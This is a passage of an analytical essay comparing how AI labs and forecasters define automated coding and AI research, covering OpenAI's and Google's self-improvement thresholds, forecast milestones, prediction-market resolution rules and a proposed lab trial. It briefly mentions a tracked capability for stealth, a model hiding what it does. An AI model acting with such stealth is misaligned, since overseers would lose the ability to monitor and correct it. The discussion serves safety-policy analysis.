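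A mid-career engineer is a higher standard than the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's old policy, but the AI doesn't have to replace anyone. Suppose a researcher who spends half her week coding gets a full-time assistant who codes as well as she does. Together they can do three times as much coding as she did alone, or twice as much if she stops coding and spends the whole week on other work. These multiples are in the same range as many estimates of how much AI already helps lab staff, such as the AI Futures Project's estimate of about 2x coding uplift in August.

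Because the level depends on impact, an AI could reach it without being able to work alone. The AIs in the earlier example, which triple a lab's coding but would produce nothing if the engineers left, would probably qualify.

OpenAI treats reaching its High threshold as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. The main requirement at this level is tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

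In November 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as calling GPT-6.2 Astra the first model meeting this level that it was deploying externally. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had therefore not met it, though a model that OpenAI used only internally could have done so earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models, has a section on the evaluations behind the High rating but none on evaluations for Critical self-improvement. For biological risks, it has separate sections on High and Critical.

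GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got the same average score in Epoch AI's tests of real work, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating. An assistant can be very useful even if somebody has to correct everything it does, and Epoch's tasks included planning research and designing graphics, which aren't a research engineer's main work.

### Five times the pace of 2024

A model reaches the Critical level if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough:

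- The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this the leading indicator, because it could appear before research visibly speeds up.
- The model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the lab sustains this pace for several months. This is the lagging indicator.

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models. It says this step would have to take just four weeks to meet its threshold, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, the same step would take ten weeks. Anthropic's threshold requires roughly a doubling, and a lab could be well past that and still be far from OpenAI's threshold.

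The pace test doesn't require AI to do all the research, even though OpenAI presents the test as a definition of full automation. If people still chose every experiment but AI made the lab five times as fast, the model would be Critical. Lifland's median guess in *AI 2027* implied that a superhuman coder would make overall progress 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. That is just short of OpenAI's threshold, and the difference is well within the uncertainty of such a guess.

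It is also hard to say what counts as a generation. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, or just under 11 weeks. If the step between them was as large as the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI was moving almost twice as fast as in 2024, but if it was half as large, there was no acceleration. Somebody would have to choose a scale for comparing the two steps, and the previous section showed how much such choices can change the result. One quick release also wouldn't be enough, because three months of sustained progress at four weeks per generation would mean about three new generations in a row.

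*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 critique, objects that OpenAI has no criterion for the "superhuman research-scientist" in its leading indicator. AI is already superhuman at some narrow parts of research, so the term must mean something broader, but OpenAI doesn't specify what. For example, it's unclear whether an AI would qualify if it ran experiments better than any scientist but was worse at choosing them.

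The critique also objects that OpenAI certifies its own models. Under the framework, an internal group of company leaders makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. The lack of outside review matters more for self-improvement than for most risks, because much of the evidence is about how OpenAI's own staff work.

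If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where it has already been tested. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in that category and moved work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 3, when the company released the model with stronger safeguards.

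In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power for a set of training jobs on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. Researchers could respond similarly to a halt for self-improvement, by moving to slightly weaker models that are still good at AI research.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI's public goals for automating research are separate from its safety levels. In an October 2025 livestream, the company's chief executive said it was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the second goal.

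On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This is a fairly low bar because it leaves people to choose the task and define it well, which is often the hard part of research. It also doesn't specify a success rate. An AI that finishes half of its three-day tasks would be much less useful than one that finishes nine tenths of them, but both could be described as able to carry out such tasks.

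| What OpenAI reported | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor | Researchers delegate a lot of work |
| The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay | Heavy use is normal, not limited to a few enthusiasts |
| More than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention | Agents often need help with tasks shorter than a day |
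| Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August | Research may be faster, but computing power had also grown |
| High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote | People still decide what to work on |

The figure of 3.1 workdays means about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, which a researcher could roughly reach by leaving one agent on around the clock. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

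OpenAI's figures on success are closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But it counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which leaves out work that is hard to check. Other tests have found agents weakest at that kind of work.

Several news outlets reported the announcement as OpenAI's own assessment. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) was the most skeptical, noting that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The claim is still believable, mainly because the definition is so easy to meet. Agents had already done months of work on easy-to-check software with occasional human reminders, so it would be surprising if they couldn't do any of OpenAI's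 well-defined research tasks of a few days.

The 2028 goal is less clear. Bellan described the future researcher as "fully automated", while OpenAI now describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Supervision could mean approving a research program once a month or correcting an experiment every hour.

The goal is also close to OpenAI's Critical level. A competent automated researcher would meet the goal without being superhuman, but a slightly better one could require the company to halt development. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. It also says it would slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable.

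### Google's two levels

Google DeepMind distinguishes speeding up research from replacing researchers more clearly than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has an acceleration level, which AI reaches when its use makes AI progress substantially faster. It also has an automation level, which requires AI that can do all the work of a Google research team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

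Both are "critical capability levels", Google's term for abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the company first runs early-warning tests, then analyzes a model's abilities more fully and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1, which Google published in April 2026, kept separate levels for AI research but put them in the same part of the framework as misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also introduced "tracked" capability levels. The tracked level in that part covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly whether a model could hide what it is doing and understands its circumstances. An AI that did much of a lab's research would be more dangerous if it also had these abilities.

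An AI can reach Google's automation level while costing about as much as the people it replaces, whereas a superhuman coder must be far faster than people and cheap enough to run in many copies. But an AI that could replace a team only at ten times the team's cost would not meet Google's cost condition.

Whether an AI is cheaper than a human team depends on which costs count. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and uses $40 million of computing power for its experiments. An AI could do the team's work for $2 million, but it chooses experiments badly and needs twice as many to make the same progress. The AI costs a fifth as much as the team if only labor counts, but $82 million against the team's $50 million if experiments count too. Poor research taste would then raise the measured cost, even if the AI eventually got the same results.

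The acceleration level has no such condition, but the word "substantially" makes it hard to apply. AI that made progress 1.2 times as fast would save a lab two months a year, and people would disagree about whether that is substantial.

### An AI that writes all the code

Suppose a lab has an AI that does all the coding in the widest sense, including running the training jobs, but leaves experiment design to people. The table applies four of the five questions to each threshold and shows whether this AI could meet it.

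| Threshold | What AI must do | Baseline | Speed and cost | May humans remain? | Could the coding AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a research engineer | A strong mid-career engineer for each researcher, compared with 2024 | No separate requirement | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical by ability | Research science | Human scientists, whom it must surpass | No separate requirement | Not as a necessary part of the research | No |
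| OpenAI, Critical by pace | Anything that speeds up progress enough | Progress in 2024 | Five times as fast for several months | Yes | Only if coding speeds up research enormously |
| OpenAI's intern | Well-defined research tasks | Tasks that take a skilled researcher up to a few days | None given | Yes, to direct it | Mostly |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Advance deep learning and alignment | None given | None given | Yes, to supervise | Probably not |
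| Google, acceleration | Anything that speeds up progress enough | The earlier pace of AI progress | Substantially faster | Yes | Possibly |
| Google, automation | All the work of a research team | A Google team | Comparable cost | Not in the team's work | No |

The coding AI could do most of the intern's work but not all of it, because some well-defined research tasks include analyzing results. For example, a researcher might ask for a comparison of two training recipes and expect a conclusion as well as a working program. The coding AI could run the comparison but would leave the conclusion to her.

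Whether automated coding would meet the thresholds based on pace depends on how people use the time they save. The previous section's rough calculation found that instant coding would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast if researchers had been spending half their time on coding. That might be enough for Google's acceleration level but is far below OpenAI's fivefold pace. Under Lifland's estimate, the superhuman coder comes much closer to that pace because a lab with so much spare coding labor could change what it works on, for example by spending far more effort on making its experiments efficient.

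OpenAI and Google hold most of the evidence on whether each of the seven thresholds has been met. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders can get some idea of a company's pace from how often it releases models and how well they perform, but they cannot see whether a research team at Google still needs its researchers.

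## Why forecasts of automated coding are hard to compare and resolve

A forecast that coding will be "fully automated" by a certain year could refer to any row of the table below. The columns are the five questions from the first section.

| Definition | Which work? | Human baseline | Speed and cost | May humans remain? | Who can observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code, such as 90% | Writing code | None | None | Yes, in every other role | The lab, by its own counting rule |
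| Superhuman coder (SC) | All coding, including the code for experiments | The lab's best engineer | 30 times as fast, with 30 copies per engineer on 5% of computing power | Not in coding | The lab, by testing the AI |
| Automated Coder (AC), present-day test | All of a present-day lab's coding | The lab's coders without AI | The same pace of work, on 5% of computing power | Not in coding | Nobody, unless a lab removes its coders |
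| AC, layoff wording | All software engineering at the lab of the day | The lab's engineers without AI | None stated | Yes, if the lab would rather lose them than lose AI | The lab's leaders, by guessing |
| Anthropic's threshold | Anything that speeds up progress | The fastest sustained progress before AI helped much | Twice as fast | Yes | Anthropic and any evaluators it admits |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a research engineer's | A strong mid-career engineer for each researcher, compared with 2024 | None stated | Yes | OpenAI |
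| OpenAI, Critical | Research science, or anything that speeds up progress enough | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | Five times as fast, if judged by pace | Yes, if judged by pace | OpenAI |
| Google, acceleration | Anything that speeds up progress | The earlier pace | "Substantially" faster | Yes | Google |
| Google, automation | All the work of a research team | A Google team | Comparable cost | Not in the team's work | Google |

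Only the first row depends on something a lab can count in its ordinary records. The others require someone, usually a lab employee, to run an experiment, estimate a rate of progress or make a judgment.

### The same lab under every definition

Imagine a lab where AIs write 99% of the code. Engineers decide how to structure it and review every change, and researchers choose the experiments. Overall progress is 1.7 times as fast as it was before AI helped much.

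| Definition | Has the lab met it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code, at 90% | Yes | AIs write 99% |
| SC | Almost certainly not | *AI 2027*'s forecasters expected an SC to make progress three to five times as fast |
| AC, present-day test | Unknown | Nobody knows what the AIs would produce without the engineers |
| AC, layoff wording | Unknown | The lab's leaders could state a preference, but it would rest on the same guess |
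| Anthropic's threshold | Not by the observed pace | It would be met if the lab expected to reach 2x and AI was plausibly the cause |
| OpenAI, High | Probably | The speedup is larger than one assistant per researcher would be likely to give |
| OpenAI, Critical | Almost certainly not | The pace is far below 5x, and people still choose the experiments |
| Google, acceleration | Probably | A year's progress now takes seven months, but "substantially" has no number |
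| Google, automation | Probably not | People still do part of every team's work |

It is unclear whether the lab has an AC because the description doesn't explain why engineers still structure and review the code. Without guidance, the AIs might make such a mess of the codebase that their output would collapse within months. Or they might be able to do both jobs well, but company rules require a person to approve every change. The lab probably has an AC in the second case but not in the first, although an outsider couldn't tell the two cases apart.

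The same doubt applies to the researchers. They choose the experiments, but this doesn't prove that an AI would choose worse ones.

The faster pace doesn't settle the question either. Cotra calculates that progress at 1.7 times the old rate means algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes nearly six times as much research labor if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend. But AIs that give this much help might still produce nothing on their own.

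The lab would also fall short of Kwa's milestone of automating 99% of research tasks, since structuring code, reviewing it and designing experiments surely make up more than 1% of those tasks.

### How comparisons go wrong

In April 2026, FutureSearch published a chart of median forecasts for "Superhuman Coder" (SC), with points for April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. The accompanying text gives Kokotajlo's January median as late 2029 and Lifland's as early 2032. The AI Futures Project gave the same dates for Automated Coder (AC), a weaker milestone, in an update that FutureSearch cites as a source. So the chart almost certainly starts with SC forecasts and then switches to AC forecasts.

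This hides part of the change in Lifland's view. His SC median was 2030 in April 2025, so he appears to have moved it back by about two years. But the SC is the harder milestone, so his SC median in January was presumably later than early 2032. FutureSearch makes the opposite mistake with Jurkovic, overstating the change by comparing his SC median of 2028 with a later forecast for AGI, which should arrive after the SC.

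The January and April sets of dates can be compared directly because both are for the AC. But FutureSearch's own forecast of 2031 is for the SC. It looks more cautious than Lifland's April median of mid-2030, but the two forecasts might be almost the same if they were for the same milestone.

Another common mistake is to compare a forecaster's most likely year (the mode) with a median. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A newspaper that reported first the mode and later the median could report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

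*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and others for comparing the original story's mode of 2027 with a later result from the new model. That result came from one run with every input set to its median, so it can differ from the median of many runs. The inputs were also Lifland's, but the newspapers treated the result as Kokotajlo's view.

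Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline", but his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) contrasts 2027 with the early 2030s, but the first date is for autonomous coding and the second is for autonomous AI research.

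The forecasters were partly responsible because, as they admitted, they had not reported their old medians or new modes very prominently. Still, careful readers could have found the old median. Scott Alexander wrote at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. He explained that the story stayed in 2027 both "because it would be annoying to change" and because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year.

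Forecasts also differ in what they assume about the rest of the world. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", while FutureSearch expected later dates partly because governments might intervene. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance if nobody slows AI development and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her overall probability is

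0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The forecaster's 60% assumes that labs don't slow down. A prediction market at 40% would match her unconditional forecast exactly, but a reader who saw only the 60% would think the two disagreed. If labs do slow down, as the AI Futures Project urges, nobody will find out whether the 60% was reasonable.

Identical numbers can measure different things. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Greenblatt of a 1.7x increase in research labor. By Cotra's arithmetic, that increase makes algorithms improve only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 times as fast. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. A third 1.7x figure, for an imagined lab, includes speedups from every cause. If AI is responsible for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone makes the lab's progress 1.56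 times as fast.

### Three open questions

Prediction markets and forecasting surveys need a rule for resolving questions, that is, for deciding whether an event has happened. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the person who writes a question also resolves it.

Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) is due to resolve on February 1, 2027. It resolves YES if there are "no demonstrable economically valuable coding tasks" that a person can do and an AI cannot. One repeatable demonstration of such a task is enough for a NO, as is a benchmark that AI has not saturated and that contains a task a human can do alone. The market's probability of YES was 32% in July 2025. Accrue, a prediction-market tracker, showed it at 8% in June 2026.

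The creator later added that the AI must be able to replace any human developer "100% in all their technical work", including designing architecture and monitoring systems, but exempted technical work specific to AI research. The question could therefore resolve YES even if AI couldn't do the coding that matters most to an AI lab. It could also resolve NO even if an AC existed, because failing at one task unrelated to AI labs could be enough.

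The price also reflects more than traders' estimates of the probability. One trader bet on NO with the comment "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." Traders who think their winnings would be worthless after a YES have a reason to bet on NO, however likely they think a YES is.

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) includes the prediction that AIs can do everything taught by a computer science degree. Traders gave it a 48% chance in February 2026. The market's creator is due to resolve it at the end of December, based on whether there is "established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer". This criterion differs from the prediction, because degrees include theory that few junior engineers use and leave out some of what the job involves.

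The creator doesn't say whose consensus counts. Engineers, company executives and economists could easily disagree, and any consensus might form long after AI was good enough. When a trader asked about a revenue prediction on the same page, the creator reread the original story and checked the interpretation with three AI chatbots. This was a sensible way to interpret a sentence, but it can't produce a consensus about software engineers.

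METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put far more work into a question about AI research. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be at least three times the old pace. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, but these forecasts are more than a year older than METR's findings at Anthropic.

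Resolving the question requires estimating how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. Under METR's definition, an imaginary team has about three months to adapt the old algorithms. A panel of experts then judges when two models are equally good, using benchmarks and other investigations of their economic value. The panel is theoretical, so nobody is assigned to make this judgment.

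Nobody could check the panel's answer directly either, because that would require running an old algorithm with nearly two billion times its original computing power, which is impossible. Effective compute grew by that much over those six years, by Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year. METR also found signs in participants' written reasoning that some had understood the terms differently, despite the work put into the wording.

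Forecasting questions can be resolved even when their criteria are vague. A Manifold question about whether there would be entry-level AI coders resolved NO on January 6, 2026, the same month Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The question's creator had said the simplest way to reach a YES was for tech companies to start using AI for entry-level coding work. One trader called this "nebulous" and expected AI to amplify people without replacing them one for one. The NO resolution fits that expectation but reveals little about how much coding AI could do.

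The opposite approach is to ask only about public statements. The creator of the "all living humans" market wrote a question, listed on Accrue, about whether a major tech company other than Anthropic would report that at least 98% of its code was AI-generated. The question closed at 4%. Such a question is easy to resolve, but a company could make it resolve YES by changing how it counts, and could report 98% while still needing all its engineers.

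Better forecasters do not solve the problem of ambiguous resolution criteria. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but he also complains that prediction markets keep "gaming resolution criteria". An excellent forecaster who knows that a question's creator interprets words oddly will forecast the creator's ruling rather than the event readers care about.

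### Obstacles to a ruling

No lab normally works without engineers or without AI, so to check for an AC it would have to try working each way on some of its projects. This would be expensive, and its engineers might refuse to give up AI, as some developers did in METR's experiments. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. Engineers who have spent three years directing AIs may be slower at coding by hand than they used to be. AIs could then meet the layoff wording without having improved, because the engineers had lost their skills.

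The best evidence is also private. Redwood Research expected that resolving Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027 would be messy and slow for some kinds of automation. The creator of the Manifold page on *AI 2027* left out questions that seemed impossible to resolve, such as whether OpenAI had a secret model helping with its research. That question is much closer to what forecasters want to know than whether AI can do a computer science degree. Even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could not publish the evidence it found most informative.

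Labs also have reasons to bias their judgments of whether they have reached a milestone. A company gains publicity by announcing that it has automated some of its research, but crossing a safety threshold can require costly precautions or a halt. The same company might therefore be quick to announce an automated researcher and slow to find that it had crossed a threshold. Some predictions by labs cannot be scored properly even afterward. Redwood Research pointed out that it was unclear what probability Anthropic gave its forecast, because phrases such as "we expect" suggested more than 50% but some of its other statements did not.

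Another difficulty is that the job changes as AI takes over parts of it. Suppose that in 2024 a lab's engineers spent 60% of their time writing code, 25% debugging, 10% reviewing and 5% on structure. AI then takes over the writing and debugging, so the engineers split their time between reviewing and structure.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much of the engineers' 2024 work does AI now do? | 85% |
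| How much of the engineers' current work does AI do? | 0% |

Both answers are correct. A forecast of the share of engineering work that AI can do needs a date for its list of tasks, and most forecasts don't include one.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* handles this unusually well. It concerns how soon humans will stop coding after AI solves current benchmarks, and it lists the core coding work, such as writing new code, testing it and submitting changes. It still resolves if every software engineer keeps the title but becomes a kind of "AI manager". The imagined lab's engineers have nearly reached that point, because they decide and review but write almost no code. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't cover whether the lab could do without them.

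Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because anyone can read a score, but before the deadline they can become too imprecise to resolve the question. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covered Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026, 24 hours, as well as her 20th and 80th percentiles, about 15 and 40 hours. A question about whether AI had passed 24 hours would have had no clear answer.

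It is also somewhat unclear what a time horizon measures. Filan pointed out on AXRP that METR's human times come from people who finished the task. If only one person in 10,000 can do a set of one-hour tasks, an AI that does 30% of them has a 50% time horizon below one hour, even though it outperforms nearly everyone on them.

Even a clear benchmark result would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Epoch AI notes that people who expect equally fast progress on benchmarks can still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because they interpret the benchmarks differently. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Lifland said on AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to automate coding, so a time horizon of one year would convince some forecasters but not others.

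### Whether vagueness matters

One could reasonably argue that no definition deserves this much attention, because AIs take over coding one task at a time and any date for full automation is partly arbitrary. Mowshowitz argues that recursive self-improvement is "not technically one singular moment", but that thinking of a point at which it has clearly begun is still very useful. A forecaster can likewise use the AC as a rough marker between today's AI and AI that does the research. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a change in wording that moved the date by a year would make little difference.

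This is a good defense of the AC as a way of thinking about the future, but an arbitrary line can still be precise. People's judgment doesn't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday, yet everyone can agree on whether someone has turned eighteen.

Changing the definition of the AC can also move a forecast by more than the gap between two forecasters. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, setting the threshold for the AC at a coding uplift of 32x instead of 3x delays it by 20 months. His August median and Halstead's were only 14 months apart. Without a shared threshold, nobody can tell whether two such forecasters disagree about AI or about what counts as an AC.

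Vague predictions are also easy to call correct afterward, because if a prediction could refer to any of nine milestones, one of them will probably arrive near the predicted date. Labs have also tied actions to some of these milestones. OpenAI has committed to halting development of a model that reaches its Critical level, so it needs to decide on a particular day whether a particular model has reached it.

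### A question that somebody could resolve

A trial inside a lab could avoid most of these obstacles. In the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed once they supposed that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. Their medians for a threefold acceleration became 20.5% and 18%. A test on real coding projects of similar length might therefore be informative too. The question could be:

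> Before January 1, 2029, will an outside evaluator publish a trial at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in which AIs working without engineers complete coding projects at least 75% as fast as the lab's usual teams?

It would need five rules.

1. The evaluator picks 200 projects at random from those that the lab's researchers have requested and that the lab expects to take two to six weeks. Half go at random to AIs alone. The usual teams do the rest, with their usual AI tools.
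2. On the AI-only projects, researchers may explain what they want and answer questions, but no person may write, structure, debug or review the code.
3. Each project includes a second change, which the researcher requests three months after the first version is finished. The clock runs only while work is under way, and stops when engineers who don't know which group did the work accept the result.
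4. The AIs' use of computing power must be low enough that the lab could do all its coding this way on 5% of its total.
5. The evaluator takes no payment from the lab, publishes the times for both groups and rules on the central estimate. If nobody publishes a trial by the deadline, the question is void.

The trial uses the lab's usual teams for comparison, so nobody has to work without AI. The 75% figure comes from Cotra's threshold for full automation. In any lab with a large coding uplift, that threshold is a higher standard than the AC. A YES in such a lab would be strong evidence of an AC, at least for projects like these. A NO would not rule one out, because the AIs in the earlier example, which produce 110 units alone, qualify as an AC but would fail the trial.

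The second change gives the AIs a reason to structure the code well the first time. Three months is too short to show whether a codebase will stay healthy for years, but a longer delay would make the result much less useful to forecasters.

Even with 200 projects, if completion times typically vary by a factor of two, the trial would measure the ratio between the groups only to within about 20%. AIs that were truly 75% as fast could easily come out at 65% or 85%. Resolving the forecast on the central estimate would always give an answer, but it could be wrong.

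Voiding the question if there is no trial prevents secrecy from counting as a NO. But labs would be more likely to agree to a trial if they expected their AIs to do well, so the trials that took place would be more likely to produce a YES. Forecasters should therefore also estimate the chance that at least one lab will publish a trial by the deadline, allowing for a deliberate slowdown, a lack of interest and labs' reluctance to leave a hundred projects without engineers.

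The question doesn't test research taste, since people choose every project. It also doesn't cover the SC's thirtyfold speed, coding jobs longer than six weeks, or emergencies such as a failing training run that somebody must repair overnight. A lab without the computing power to run more experiments could pass the trial even if its overall progress was hardly faster than before. Researchers may also request only projects they know AIs can handle, so the evaluator would also need to compare their requests with those from before the lab relied on AI.
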